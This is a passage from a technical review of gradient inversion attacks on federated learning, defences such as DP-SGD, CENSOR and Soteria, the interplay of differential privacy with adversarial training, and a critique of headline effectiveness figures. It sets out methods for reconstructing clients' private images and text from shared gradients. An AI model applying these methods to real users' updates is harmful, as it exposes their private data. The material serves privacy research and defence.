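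With two records in the batch, the client sends the sum of their gradients. If the second record is (0.6, 0, 0.9) and its slope at the first neuron is 0.3, the client sends (0.28, 0.4, 0.52) and 0.8. Division now gives (0.35, 0.5, 0.65), a blend of the two records. Many networks use neurons that output zero whenever y is negative, and a record that leaves a neuron at zero contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one record in the batch activates a neuron, division still recovers that record exactly. A malicious server can choose the weights to make this happen more often. *ARES* (2026) describes an attack of this kind that works on large batches without changing the network's architecture.

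The calculation also defeats a defence called PRECODE, which adds a random step near the end of the network to obscure what the earlier layers have extracted. Balunović and colleagues attacked a fully connected network protected by PRECODE and recovered the images perfectly in every experiment. The random step changes ∂L/∂y at the first layer, but this change appears in both gradients and cancels.

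### Searching for a matching gradient

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in an image, so division gives a blend of patches. Attackers therefore usually rely on the search described earlier, which adjusts a dummy record until its gradient matches the client's. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, write the standard version as

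minimise over x′: 1 − cos(g(x′), g) + λ · TV(x′)

Here g is the client's gradient, g(x′) is the dummy's, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. TV is total variation, which is high when neighbouring pixels differ sharply, so the last term favours smooth images.

The attacker can often work out the label before reconstructing the input. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for each class's logit is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is correct. If a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the first is correct, the gradients are −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. *CENSOR* notes that the inputs to the last layer are normally never negative, so only the correct class has a negative weight gradient.

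Larger batches make the search harder. A batch of four images has four times as many unknown pixels as one image, but the update stays the same size. In *CENSOR*'s tests on undefended networks, the average SSIM of the best attack's reconstructions fell from 0.45 with one image to 0.23 with four. Labels are also harder to infer when two records share one. However, Wei and colleagues report successful attacks on whole batches of 16 when the records came from one or two classes and looked alike, as faces and digits do. A phone that holds photographs of one person may therefore get less protection from a large batch than benchmark results suggest.

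Running several local training steps before sharing an update also helps, because the server receives only their combined update, not the gradient at each step. In tests by Wei and colleagues, reconstructions became worse as the number of local steps rose from one to nine.

Gradients shrink as a model learns, and *CENSOR* found that four out of five attacks produced good images only in the first few epochs (passes through the data). The fifth, GGL, still produced clear images later, but they didn't match the originals. Given updates from six different photographs of birds, it returned six very similar birds. It had inferred the label and used an image generator to draw a typical example, so its output was closer to that of model inversion.

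### Noise with and without a privacy budget

A client can add Gaussian noise to its gradient without calculating a privacy budget. This noise may stop an attack, but it gives no finite ε without the clipping used in DP-SGD.

Wei and colleagues tested noise with and without clipping. On photographs of faces, unclipped noise strong enough to stop reconstruction reduced accuracy from 69.5% to 34.4%. With clipping at C = 4 and a noise multiplier of σ = 6, accuracy fell only to 64.9%. The unclipped noise may have been stronger than necessary, so clipping may not account for the whole 30-point difference.

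The table gives their results for clipped noise. The researchers counted a reconstruction as successful if its average squared error was below 0.4.

| Data | Accuracy, no noise | Accuracy, fixed noise | Accuracy, shrinking noise | Error, no noise | Error, fixed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.0% | 95.6% | 97.7% | 0.014 | 4.95 |
| FashionMNIST | 86.1% | 82.6% | 85.4% | 0.014 | 4.92 |
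| CIFAR-10 | 67.4% | 63.3% | 64.2% | 0.123 | 2.77 |
| Faces | 69.5% | 64.9% | 68.3% | 0.174 | 2.79 |

All the reconstructions failed by a wide margin, but accuracy fell by two to five points. The shrinking noise, which Wei and colleagues also propose against poisoning, blocked them just as well and reduced accuracy less. It decreases partly on a schedule and partly in line with the longest gradient in each batch. Tying the noise to the longest gradient complicates the formal guarantee, because the usual calculation assumes a ceiling fixed in advance, and the longest gradient depends on the private data.

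Even properly calibrated noise can be too weak. *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* (2022) uses a second network to clean up degraded reconstructions when attacking several defences, including FedCDP, which clips every example's gradient and adds noise to achieve differential privacy. The study concludes that differentially private training may need careful redesign. A successful reconstruction would be consistent with the bounds from Balle, Hayes and their colleagues, which allow good reconstructions when ε is large enough. But it would show that readers can infer little about a defence's strength from the label "differentially private" unless they also know ε.

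### Deleting part of the update

Clients sometimes delete most of an update to save bandwidth, usually keeping only the largest entries. Wei and colleagues found that deleting 10% of the entries hardly affected accuracy but left the data exposed, while deleting 90% protected the data but lowered accuracy.

The linear layer shows why moderate deletion does little to prevent reconstruction. Suppose one record activates 250 neurons and the client deletes half of all the gradient entries at random. The attacker can recover a pixel from any neuron whose bias gradient and weight gradient for that pixel both survive, and each neuron has a 1/4 chance of meeting this condition. The chance that none of them does is (3/4)^250, or about 10^−31.

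In other networks, the attacker has to allow for the missing entries. Balunović and colleagues show that the best attack looks for the record x that maximises

log p(g | x) + log p(x)

where p(g | x) is the probability that a client with record x would send the update g, and p(x) is how plausible the record is. Every defence changes p(g | x), so every defence has its own best attack. For Gaussian noise, the first term reduces to the squared distance between the two gradients. For random deletion, the attacker should also allow for the chance that each entry has been replaced by zero.

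The experiments used CIFAR-10 images with a batch size of one and measured reconstruction quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a PSNR of 20 corresponds to an average squared error of 0.01, and a PSNR of 10 to 0.1. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the squared-distance attack scored 21.8. When the client also deleted half the entries, that attack scored 16.6, but an attack designed for deletion scored 20.7, so deletion protected the images much less than the first attack suggested. After 500 training steps, the best scores with and without deletion were both about 18.6, so deletion had added no protection.

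Soteria deletes entries more selectively. The client works out which changes to one layer's internal representation would most distort a reconstructed image and alters that layer's gradient to match, leaving the other layers' gradients accurate. Balunović and colleagues attacked this defence by matching only the gradients of the unprotected layers. Early in training, their attack recovered images almost perfectly, even though the protected layer held about 80% of the network's weights. An attacker who does not know which layer is protected can try each in turn.

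Balunović and colleagues also broke ATS, a defence that heavily transforms the training images to make gradients harder to invert. Their attack recovered large parts of the transformed images in the first rounds of training, though ATS worked well later. They recommend testing defences throughout training, since a test at the end could miss most of the leakage.

### Sending a different gradient

*CENSOR* replaces the true gradient with one at right angles to it. For each layer, the client:

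1. draws a random direction;
2. subtracts the part that lies along the true gradient;
3. rescales the remainder to the length of the true gradient.

If the true gradient is (3, 4) and the random direction is (1, 0), subtracting the part along (3, 4) leaves (0.64, −0.48), which the client rescales to (4, −3). In two dimensions, this update would reveal the true gradient apart from its sign, but in a layer with a million weights, a vast number of gradients are at right angles to any given update. The client makes 20 such candidates and sends the one that lowers its loss the most.

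The table compares *CENSOR* with other defences on ImageNet images. The first attack searches over pixels, and the other two use image generators. The figures are average SSIM scores, so lower ones mean better protection.

| Defence | Pixel search (IG) | Generator (GIAS) | Generator (GIFD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Clipping without noise | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
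| Keeping only the largest entries | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Soteria | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| *CENSOR* | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Each figure averages the best of four attempts on each of only ten images, so small differences mean little. Clipping did badly, as expected, because it shortens a gradient without changing its direction, and these attacks compare directions. Soteria appears excellent against the pixel search, but Balunović and colleagues defeated it with a similar search that left out one layer.

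With 100 clients and 2,000 rounds of training on CIFAR-10, models reached about 86% accuracy with or without *CENSOR*. This is hard to explain, because a small step at right angles to the gradient should barely change the loss.

The published pseudocode suggests one possible reason. The client starts with the true gradient and replaces it only when a candidate lowers the loss, so if every candidate fails, the client sends the true gradient with no protection. This would also fit the paper's finding that attackers recovered some meaningful images when clients tried one or five candidates, but not when they tried 10 or 20. The paper instead attributes the better protection to finding a better candidate.

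The paper includes an adaptive attack based on EOT, which averages over many random draws as it does in evasion, but this did not improve the reconstructions. Averaging may be a poor way to attack this defence, since random directions tend to cancel out. An attacker with a shortlist of possible records could instead compute each record's gradient and look for one exactly at right angles to the update in every layer. The other records' gradients would usually be close to a right angle but not exactly at one, so this attack should identify the right record, though it could not reconstruct an unknown image.

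### Text

Text is harder to recover by gradual adjustment because a token can't be changed slightly, but an attacker sometimes has an easier way to find out which words a client used. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token, and a training step normally changes only the embeddings of tokens in the batch. The attacker can then identify those tokens from the non-zero rows of the embedding gradient. Clients can prevent this by leaving the embeddings unchanged during training (freezing them).

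*Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack called GRAB that works with frozen embeddings. It alternates between two searches. The first adjusts continuous stand-ins for the tokens while estimating which neurons dropout randomly switched off during the client's training. The second tries to put the recovered tokens in the right order, treating padding as a token so the attacker does not need to know each text's length.

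The GRAB attack recovered 92.9% of the private text in the best case. Feng and colleagues tested it on clients fine-tuning models from the BERT and RoBERTa families to classify text, with batches of up to 128. When embeddings were frozen and dropout was active, its recovery rate exceeded that of the best earlier attack by up to 48.5%. They also report that it withstood gradient noise and pruning, but this does not show that it would succeed against differentially private training at a small ε. Still, the results weaken the argument that text is safe because tokens are discrete.

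### When clients train adversarially

When clients train adversarially, they compute their updates from perturbed records, but the perturbation hides almost nothing. Even if it changes every pixel value by the full 8/255, a server that recovers the perturbed image exactly has a copy of the original with a PSNR of about 30 dB. In *CENSOR*'s ImageNet tests, the best attack on undefended clients averaged only 21.4 dB.

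Adversarial training may even make reconstruction easier. *Privacy Leakage of Adversarial Training Models in Federated Learning Systems* (Zhang, Chen and Li, 2022) presents an attack designed to exploit adversarially trained models. It reports that the attack accurately reconstructs clients' images even from large batches, which normally protect them. *Model Robustness Will Hurt Data Privacy?*, a talk at the HITB security conference, also reports more leakage from adversarially trained models, but under ordinary gradient matching.

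As with the pixel searches by Mejia and colleagues, the reason may be that a robust network relies more on features people can see, so its gradients may carry more of them. Adversarially trained models also fit their training examples less closely, which would keep the gradients large for longer. In either case, a client cannot count on adversarial training for privacy and may need a separate defence to offset its effect.

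### How realistic are the attacks?

Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The project was not extended after Sweden's data protection authority concluded that gradient inversion might expose sensitive information.

Valadi and colleagues argue that attacks on images are much less practical than they appeared in early demonstrations. They tested five modern ImageNet classifiers with a server that follows the protocol. The attacker knew the correct label, and each update came from one image and one local training step. Only Swin-T leaked recognisable structure, and adding a second image to the batch reduced its reconstruction to near noise. Three object-detection networks also resisted the attack under normal training.

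Small design choices strongly affected whether images leaked. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales their internal values during training using the average and spread of the current batch. A version of the small ResNet-18 network that normalised before each convolution leaked images, but an otherwise similar version that normalised afterwards did not. The second version also leaked when clients used fixed averages instead of those of the current batch. When the rescaling depends on the private image, the attacker has to match a gradient partly shaped by that unknown image.

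To check whether a weak search caused the failures, the researchers followed the path from random noise to the true image and, at each point, compared a step towards the image with ten random steps of the same length. For the object detectors in normal training, a random step usually improved the gradient match more, so a search starting from noise had no reliable direction to follow. For some classifiers, the step towards the true image improved the match more but the attack still failed, possibly because many different images produce similar gradients.

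These results are limited because each test used one target image and the attacker had no image generator trained on similar data. Valadi and colleagues also warn that the small networks common in medical imaging resemble the ones that leaked training data.

The results in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) are harder to reconcile with the optimism of earlier work. The paper's attack calculates the training records directly instead of searching for them. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi report that an attacker who only observes an honestly trained network can recover 94–100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128 from a single FedSGD round. A server that also manipulates the model can recover more than 90% of the images in batches of several hundred. Earlier single-round attacks of this type recovered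 only about half of a batch of 100, even with full control of the weights.

The method uses an idea from codes that reconstruct a message from incomplete data. The receiver finds a packet with only one unknown block, then removes that block from the other packets, which may leave another packet with only one unknown. Similarly, an attacker who knows one record and its label can compute that record's gradient and subtract it from the batch's total, which makes the remaining records easier to isolate.

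The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because Valadi and colleagues excluded this type of attack. Direct calculation depends on particular structures in a network, such as a wide fully connected layer, so an attack that works on one network may fail on another. But a failed search or a batch of 100 no longer gives much assurance that an update is safe.

Secure aggregation uses cryptography to let the server learn the sum of many clients' updates without seeing any individual update. Unlike gradient masking, it does not change the gradients, so the server trains on the same total as before. Its protection therefore depends on how hard it is to separate one client's records from that total.

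## What happens when the defences are combined

Adversarial training protects against evasion and differential privacy against leaked records, so a developer might want to use both on the same model. But each may weaken the other. DP-SGD's clipping and noise change where a model draws its decision boundaries, which may make the model easier to fool. Adversarial training makes a model fit the region around each training record, which may expose those records.

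### Are private models easier to fool?

*Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) compared ordinary and differentially private classifiers of MNIST handwritten digits. With a noise multiplier of σ = 1.3 and a clipping threshold of C = 1, the private network was 2.6 points less accurate on unaltered images. Under FGSM, a single-step attack, the gap reached 15.4 points at r = 0.12. Under 40 steps of PGD at r = 0.2, the ordinary network was 10.15% accurate and the private one 4.36%. On CIFAR-10, images were on average about 11% closer to the private network's nearest decision boundary than to the ordinary network's.

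When the researchers raised C, however, accuracy under FGSM levelled off as r grew, and it did so at a higher value for larger C. They interpreted this as a setting where privacy and robustness do not conflict, and suggested that noisy gradients had helped training find a better solution. But FGSM is a weak attack, and accuracy that stops falling as r grows is a warning sign of gradient masking.

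In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) repeated the comparison with stronger attacks. They trained two small networks on MNIST, a custom one and an adaptation of the early LeNet design, and varied σ from 0 to 3 and C from 1 to 10. Each attack started from 1,000 test images that the model had classified correctly.

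Under PGD, the ordinary LeNet was more robust than every private version of it. Results for the custom network were mixed, but its private versions with σ = 1.3 and C = 1 or 3 were at least about as robust as the ordinary one. At r = 0.3, PGD eventually fooled most of the models on every image, but against the custom network with σ = 2 or 3 and C = 10, its success rate stopped rising after about ten steps, before reaching 100%. A researcher who used only PGD might have concluded that these two models were the most robust.

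Boenisch and colleagues then used two other attacks. The Boundary Attack, one of the decision-based attacks described earlier, needs only the model's final label. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and the researchers recorded the perturbation size it needed to succeed on every image. The table gives perturbation sizes as total lengths, where a length of 1 is equivalent to changing each of an image's 784 pixels by about 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1.

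| Network and training | Boundary Attack success, length 1 | Boundary Attack success, length 2 | Length needed by Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom, ordinary | 19.1% | 83.2% | 1.20 |
| Custom, σ = 0, C = 10 | 17.0% | 71.7% | 1.38 |
| Custom, σ = 2, C = 1 | 22.6% | 72.4% | 1.31 |
| Custom, σ = 2, C = 10 | 98.3% | 100.0% | 0.29 |
| Custom, σ = 3, C = 10 | 93.6% | 100.0% | 0.50 |
| LeNet, ordinary | 27.5% | 79.4% | 1.21 |
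| LeNet, σ = 2, C = 1 | 36.3% | 76.7% | 1.04 |
| LeNet, σ = 3, C = 10 | 91.5% | 91.8% | 0.15 |

The two custom models that had stalled PGD were the easiest to fool and the most vulnerable to adversarial examples transferred from other models. Examples generally transferred more easily from ordinary networks to private ones than in the other direction.

Boenisch and colleagues therefore concluded that the gradients were masked. An attack using only the model's predicted labels had beaten one with full access to the model, which should not happen when the gradients are informative. The gradients also gave PGD little guidance, because a few were very large and many were zero. At the first fully connected layer, they ranged from about −10 to 10 in the ordinary networks and from −200 to 200 in private versions of the custom network, and a larger share of gradients were exactly zero in the private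 networks.

The researchers also produced gradient masking on purpose. They trained three versions of the custom network with σ = 2 and C between 5 and 7, and all three kept fairly high accuracy. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed perturbations of length 1.34 to 1.82 to fool these models on every image, compared with 1.20 for the ordinary network, so by that measure they looked more robust. But the Boundary Attack fooled them on 81% to 95% of images with perturbations of length 1. Carlini–Wagner also follows gradients, which may be why it overstated the models' robustness despite succeeding on every image.

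The increase from 19% to 95% is in the success rate of the Boundary Attack, which is an evasion attack. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) mistakenly cites it as evidence that DP-SGD made membership inference, a privacy attack, more successful.

### The same budget with different robustness

The custom networks with σ = 2 had the same privacy budget at C = 1 and C = 10, because ε depends on σ and not on C. Yet the Boundary Attack succeeded 22.6% of the time at C = 1 and 98.3% of the time at C = 10. Clipping without noise did little harm, even at C = 10.

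A likely reason is that the noise has a standard deviation of σC, so a larger threshold adds more noise without adding privacy. Boenisch and colleagues used batches of 250, a learning rate of 0.05 and about 12,000 training steps. If nothing counteracted the noise, it would shift each weight by about 0.04 at C = 1 and 0.44 at C = 10. The larger shift could easily overwhelm what a small network has learned.

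*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives a bound on a privately trained network's loss under attack. The bound includes a privacy-noise term that grows with the square root of the number of training steps. This fits the experiments, but a growing bound does not prove that the loss itself grows.

### Private models that resisted attack

Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, argue that earlier studies chose poor settings. The clipping threshold and the learning rate do not affect ε, so a trainer can adjust both to improve robustness. Bu and Zhang took a network pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet images and trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10, without adversarial training. The table gives accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

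| Training | ε | Clean accuracy | r = 2/255 | r = 4/255 | r = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, tuned for accuracy | 2 | 92.87% | 33.21% | 0.16% | 0.00% |
| Private, tuned for robustness | 2 | 89.69% | 81.05% | 68.85% | 39.63% |
| Not private, tuned for accuracy | – | 94.55% | 59.56% | 15.99% | 0.00% |
| Not private, tuned for robustness | – | 94.29% | 79.79% | 53.56% | 8.14% |

At r = 4/255, two models with the same privacy budget scored 0.16% and 68.85%. Tuning for robustness lowered the private model's clean accuracy by about three points. At this radius, the tuned private model also scored 15 points higher than the non-private model tuned for robustness.

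That comparison may overstate the private model's advantage. Bu and Zhang chose the robust settings by testing at r = 2/255, where the two tuned models differ by little more than a point. A non-private model tuned at 4/255 might have closed some of the gap. The search for settings also trains many models on the same private data, while ε = 2 covers only one of them. Choosing the best of many runs can reveal a little more about the data, unless the trainer includes the search in the privacy budget or runs it on public data.

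Bu and Zhang explain the private model's advantage with a simple case. Two classes form two clouds of points, one more spread out than the other. Training adjusts only the position of a straight boundary between them. In ordinary training, the points in the spread-out cloud have larger gradients in total and move the boundary to a position that suits clean data. If the trainer clips every gradient to the same small length, the two classes influence the boundary more equally, and it can settle in a position that is more robust to perturbations. This argument depends on the clipping, not the added noise. The proof covers a model with one trainable number under particular conditions, so it shows only that private training can improve robustness.

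Masking may be a concern here too. The robust model also scored 68.85% under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, which is reassuring. But every attack that Bu and Zhang used follows the input gradient. They did not try a label-only or transfer attack, the kinds that exposed the masking in the MNIST networks. Masking seems less likely when private training changes only the last layer, but running the Boundary Attack on these models would test this more convincingly.

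### Do tuning and pretraining explain the disagreement?

Tuning seems to explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. Boenisch and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed and tried no clipping threshold below 1, while Bu and Zhang used thresholds of 0.25 or less for most of their private models. The choice of settings changed robust accuracy by almost 69 points when the network and ε were held constant.

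A private model can match an ordinary one without pretraining. Bu and Zhang also trained a small private network on FashionMNIST, apparently from scratch. At r = 8/255 and ε = 2, its robust accuracy was 54.62%, compared with 47.24% for its non-private counterpart. On MNIST, however, the private network did slightly worse at r = 16/255, with 77.67% against 82.06%. They had not chosen either private network's settings for robustness.

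Pretraining doesn't guarantee robustness either. On CelebA, the researchers started from an 18-layer network pretrained on ImageNet and trained every layer privately to recognise smiles. At r = 2/255, its accuracy fell to 1.26%, about the same as the non-private version's 1.19%. They did not search for robust settings in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether tuning could have helped.

On CIFAR-10, pretraining matters mainly because it raises the private model's clean accuracy. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) lists 65.9% as DP-SGD's best clean accuracy at ε = 2 when training from scratch. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so that network could not match the pretrained network's 68.85% accuracy under attack. However, the privacy guarantee does not cover the ImageNet images used for pretraining.

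### Adversarial training and membership inference

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training set. This can be harmful if, for example, everyone in the set had a particular disease. A simple version guesses "member" whenever the model classifies the record correctly. If half the records tested are members, the attacker is right with probability

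1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2

If a model is 95% accurate on its training records and 90% accurate on new ones, this attacker succeeds only 52.5% of the time. Adversarial training can create a second, larger gap between the model's accuracy on perturbed training records and its accuracy on perturbed new ones. If the model correctly classifies 95% of perturbed training images but only 50% of perturbed test images, an attacker who perturbs the record before submitting it would succeed 72.5% of the time.

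Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, studied how defences against evasion affect membership inference. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* reports that all six defences they tested made the attack more successful than it was against an undefended model. The intuition, as Tursynbek and colleagues summarise it, is that the defence tries to keep predictions constant around each training point, and that stability can reveal which points the trainer used.

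Duddu and colleagues attribute the effect to memorisation. To fit the adversarial examples, the model bends its decision boundary around particular training records, which gives some of them more influence over its predictions and makes the predictions for members and non-members easier to tell apart. Their survey links the risk to larger models, because they can memorise more, and cites a proof by Jamie Hayes that more training data reduces the risk. According to Tursynbek and colleagues, the same proof shows that adversarial training can lower the risk in some settings, depending on r and the size of the training set.

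The survey's framework also suggests why the two defences might interfere with each other. Adversarial training tends to smooth the loss surface and move training records away from the decision boundary, and it makes members easier to distinguish from non-members. DP-SGD has the opposite effect in all three respects.

But the framework does not clearly predict the increase in membership inference. It also associates records far from the boundary with a lower risk, so on that factor alone adversarial training should reduce the risk. When factors conflict, Duddu and colleagues rely on expert judgement to decide which one dominates. Memorisation is therefore a plausible explanation for the increase after the fact, but it is less useful for predicting what a new combination of defences will do.

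### Training one model for both

A trainer can combine the two methods by attacking each record before computing its gradient:

1. The trainer samples a batch as in DP-SGD.
2. For each record separately, PGD finds a harmful perturbation within r, using the current weights.
3. The trainer computes the parameter gradient on each perturbed record, then clips, adds noise and updates the weights as usual.

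The PGD attack in the second step uses no extra privacy budget, however many iterations it runs. Each perturbation depends only on its own record and on weights that are already differentially private, and it is never released. Whatever perturbation PGD finds, the record adds at most C to the gradient sum, so the usual calculation of ε still applies. It would not apply if the trainer computed one perturbation for the whole batch, because a record could then also change the other records' gradients.

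When the trainer uses several perturbed copies of each record, the privacy guarantee depends on how it clips their gradients. If it averages the copies' gradients and then clips the average, the record still contributes at most C. If it clips eight copies' gradients separately and adds them, one record can contribute up to 8C. The same noise would then be an eighth as large relative to one record's maximum contribution, and ε would rise more than eightfold. TRADES avoids this if the trainer combines its clean and perturbed terms into one loss for each record and clips the gradient once.

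Clipping can also weaken adversarial training. In the earlier linear example, with weights (3, −1), the gradient has a length of 0.17 on the original input (1, 1) and 0.99 on the worst input at r = 0.6. Clipping at C = 0.5 leaves the first gradient unchanged and roughly halves the second. After one step on the adversarial gradient, the worst margin is 0.42 with clipping and 1.23 without it, even before the trainer adds noise.

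Bu and Zhang tried joint training on the same pretrained network, with perturbations of up to 2/255 during training. They again measured robust accuracy with 20 steps of PGD:

| Training | ε | Clean accuracy | r = 2/255 | r = 4/255 | r = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial and private | 2 | 90.46% | 83.83% | 75.56% | 53.61% |
| Adversarial and private | 4 | 91.12% | 85.28% | 77.73% | 56.90% |
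| Adversarial and private | 8 | 91.70% | 86.12% | 78.62% | 57.84% |
| Adversarial, not private | – | 93.42% | 89.07% | 83.07% | 66.99% |

Adding differential privacy at ε = 2 lowered the adversarially trained model's clean accuracy by three points and its robust accuracy at r = 8/255 by 13 points. The model trained with both methods still had 14 points higher robust accuracy at that radius than the private model tuned for robustness without adversarial training. Raising ε from 2 to 8 recovered only about four of the 13 points of lost robust accuracy.

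The benefit of adversarial training depended on the type of perturbation. When Bu and Zhang instead limited the total length of the perturbation to 1, the jointly trained model at ε = 2 scored 38.57%, compared with 46.30% for the private model without adversarial training. Joint training also requires the extra computation of both methods.

The differential privacy guarantee still limits membership inference, regardless of how adversarial training affects memorisation. At ε = 2, and ignoring δ, an attacker who starts with even odds can be right at most 88% of the time about whether a CIFAR-10 record was in the training set. This limit is loose, and Bu and Zhang did not measure how close a real attack comes to it.

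They also suggest that robust private models should resist poisoning, because adversarial examples can serve as poisons, but they tested their models only against evasion attacks.

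## Where the published effectiveness percentages come from

All the results above depend on conditions such as the attack, the network and how much accuracy the defender gave up. Overviews of the field often leave these conditions out and quote a single percentage. One such figure has no visible source, and another depends on a doubtful baseline.

### "Up to 38%" from coarser gradients

Jha (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning: Attacks, Defenses, and Open Challenges*, describes a form of gradient masking that rounds each entry of the input gradient to b bits:

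rounded gradient = round(gradient × 2^(b−1)) / 2^(b−1)

Jha writes that using 4 bits can lower attack success rates "by up to 38%". Jha's overview contains no experiment on this and cites *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017).

"Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations", by Guo and colleagues, tests defences that change the image before the classifier receives it, for example by cropping it, compressing it, rounding its colour values to 3 bits, or rebuilding it from small patches of clean images (quilting). None of these defences rounds gradients. The 38% figure does not appear in the paper's text or tables. The results for 3-bit images appear only as curves on graphs, so someone may have estimated a difference from one of those, but the figure would then describe rounded images. Guo and colleagues call rounding images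 a weak defence when the attacker has the weights of a network trained on rounded images.

The formula also makes little sense as a defence. For the spam message (1, 1.5), the input gradient was about (−0.76, 0.38). With b = 4, the formula rounds each entry to the nearest eighth and gives (−0.75, 0.375), which points in almost the same direction. Entries smaller than 1/16 in magnitude would become zero, which could matter more for images. But an attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient directly and has no reason to round it, and an attacker who can only send queries never receives a gradient.

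Guo and colleagues report that their best defence eliminates 60% of "gray-box" attacks and 90% of black-box ones. In the gray-box tests, the attacker had the network's weights but did not know that the defender was transforming the images. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the same defences with that knowledge. They used BPDA against rounding and compression, EOT against cropping, and both together against the more elaborate transformations. At the smallest perturbation in the original paper, the new attack reduced the strongest defences' accuracy from more than 60% to 0%. Athalye and colleagues add that the defence may be stronger if the attacker lacks full details of the quilting process.

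### "Up to 50 percent" of model inversion attacks

Vijayan, Gururajan and Chan (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Defense Mechanisms Against Model Inversion Attacks*, report that their methods stop up to 50 percent of such attacks on tabular data. They tested differential privacy but neither gradient masking nor adversarial training. They also tested federated learning combined with differential privacy, encryption, extra noise on sensitive features, and a vote among three kinds of model.

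The attack also differs from the face reconstructions described earlier. The attacker queries the model and trains a small neural network to predict one sensitive attribute, such as a person's race, from the answers. The baseline is the accuracy of this attack on an undefended neural network. The table shows the results for ADULT, a set of census records, and how far the attack's accuracy fell on two other datasets.

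| Defence | Attack accuracy, ADULT | Fall in points, ADULT | Fall relative to baseline, ADULT | Fall in points, GSS | Fall in points, FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | – | – | – | – |
| Differential privacy | 49.8% | 37.4 | 43% | 29.3 | 15.9 |
| Federated learning with differential privacy | 55.3% | 31.9 | 37% | 30.2 | 14.4 |
| Encryption | 50.0% | 37.2 | 43% | 31.2 | 21.0 |
| Noise on sensitive features | 47.0% | 40.3 | 46% | 21.6 | 16.3 |
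| Vote among three models | 45.9% | 41.3 | 47% | 31.5 | 22.5 |

The paper's conclusion gives a range of roughly 30–50%, but five of the fifteen relative reductions are below 30%, and the smallest is 19%. The largest fall is 41 points, or 47% of the baseline, which was apparently rounded up to 50%.

The result for encryption is hard to believe. Encrypting data in storage and in transit protects against someone who steals files or intercepts traffic. The attacker in this study sends ordinary queries and reads the answers, which the system has to decrypt so that users can read them. Encryption should therefore make no difference to the attack, yet it appears to work as well as differential privacy. Some other difference between the defended and undefended tests probably caused much of the fall.

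The tests may have contained different racial mixes. Three of the defences left the attacker with an accuracy of about 50% and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 0.33 on ADULT. An attacker who always gave the same answer would get these scores on a test with two equally common groups, if the F1 score is an average over both groups. But if one group made up 85% of the test, an attacker who always named that group would be right 85% of the time, which is close to the undefended baseline. The attacker may therefore have learned little about race with or without these defences. Vijayan and colleagues don't report how well an attacker could do by guessing, which would have helped settle this.

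If the defended tests did have two equal groups, the largest reduction in the table, to an attack accuracy of 45.9%, is also misleading. Because that is below 50%, the attacker could reverse every answer and be right 54.1% of the time. The defence would then protect people slightly less than one that left the attacker at exactly 50%.

The abstract also says the defended models kept F1 scores above 0.85 on their intended task. In the comparison on ADULT, only the vote among three models exceeded 0.85, scoring 0.863. Differential privacy scored 0.785, with no ε given in the comparison.

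### Points, percentages and multiples

Even a sound experiment can produce different headline figures, depending on whether the reduction is reported in absolute or relative terms. When Hong and colleagues clipped gradients, one attack's success rate fell from 50% to 21%, a drop of 29 percentage points or a relative reduction of 58%. Another fell from 46.58% to 9.33%, a drop of 37 points or a relative reduction of 80%. Relative reductions can make small effects look large. For example, a fall from 2% to 1% is a 50% reduction but protects only one more target in every hundred.

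Multiples are even more sensitive to small numbers. Guo and colleagues compared their defences with ensemble adversarial training under DeepFool, an attack that moves an image towards the nearest decision boundary. Their defences kept 34.54% to 44.92% accuracy and ensemble adversarial training kept 1.84%, so they described theirs as 18 to 24 times more robust. The multiple is so large mainly because 1.84 is close to zero. Under FGSM, however, ensemble adversarial training scored 69.15% and their defences scored 31% to 50%.

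A published percentage also depends on its denominator. In one black-box test, a network using quilting classified 64% of attacked images correctly. It classified 70% correctly without an attack, and the original network classified 76% of unaltered images correctly. A paper could accurately report the result as 64%, as 91% of the quilting network's accuracy without an attack, or as 84% of the original network's accuracy.

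A relative reduction also depends on the attack used to set the baseline. The next table uses attack accuracies from *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* for 152-layer networks trained on FaceScrub. Each reduction is relative to the undefended network. The last column uses whichever version of the attack is strongest against each network.

| Defence | Reduction under standard PPA | Reduction under the strongest PPA |
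|---|---|---|
| Negative label smoothing | 87% | 29% |
| TL-DMI | 82% | 53% |
| RoLSS-SSF | 58% | 49% |
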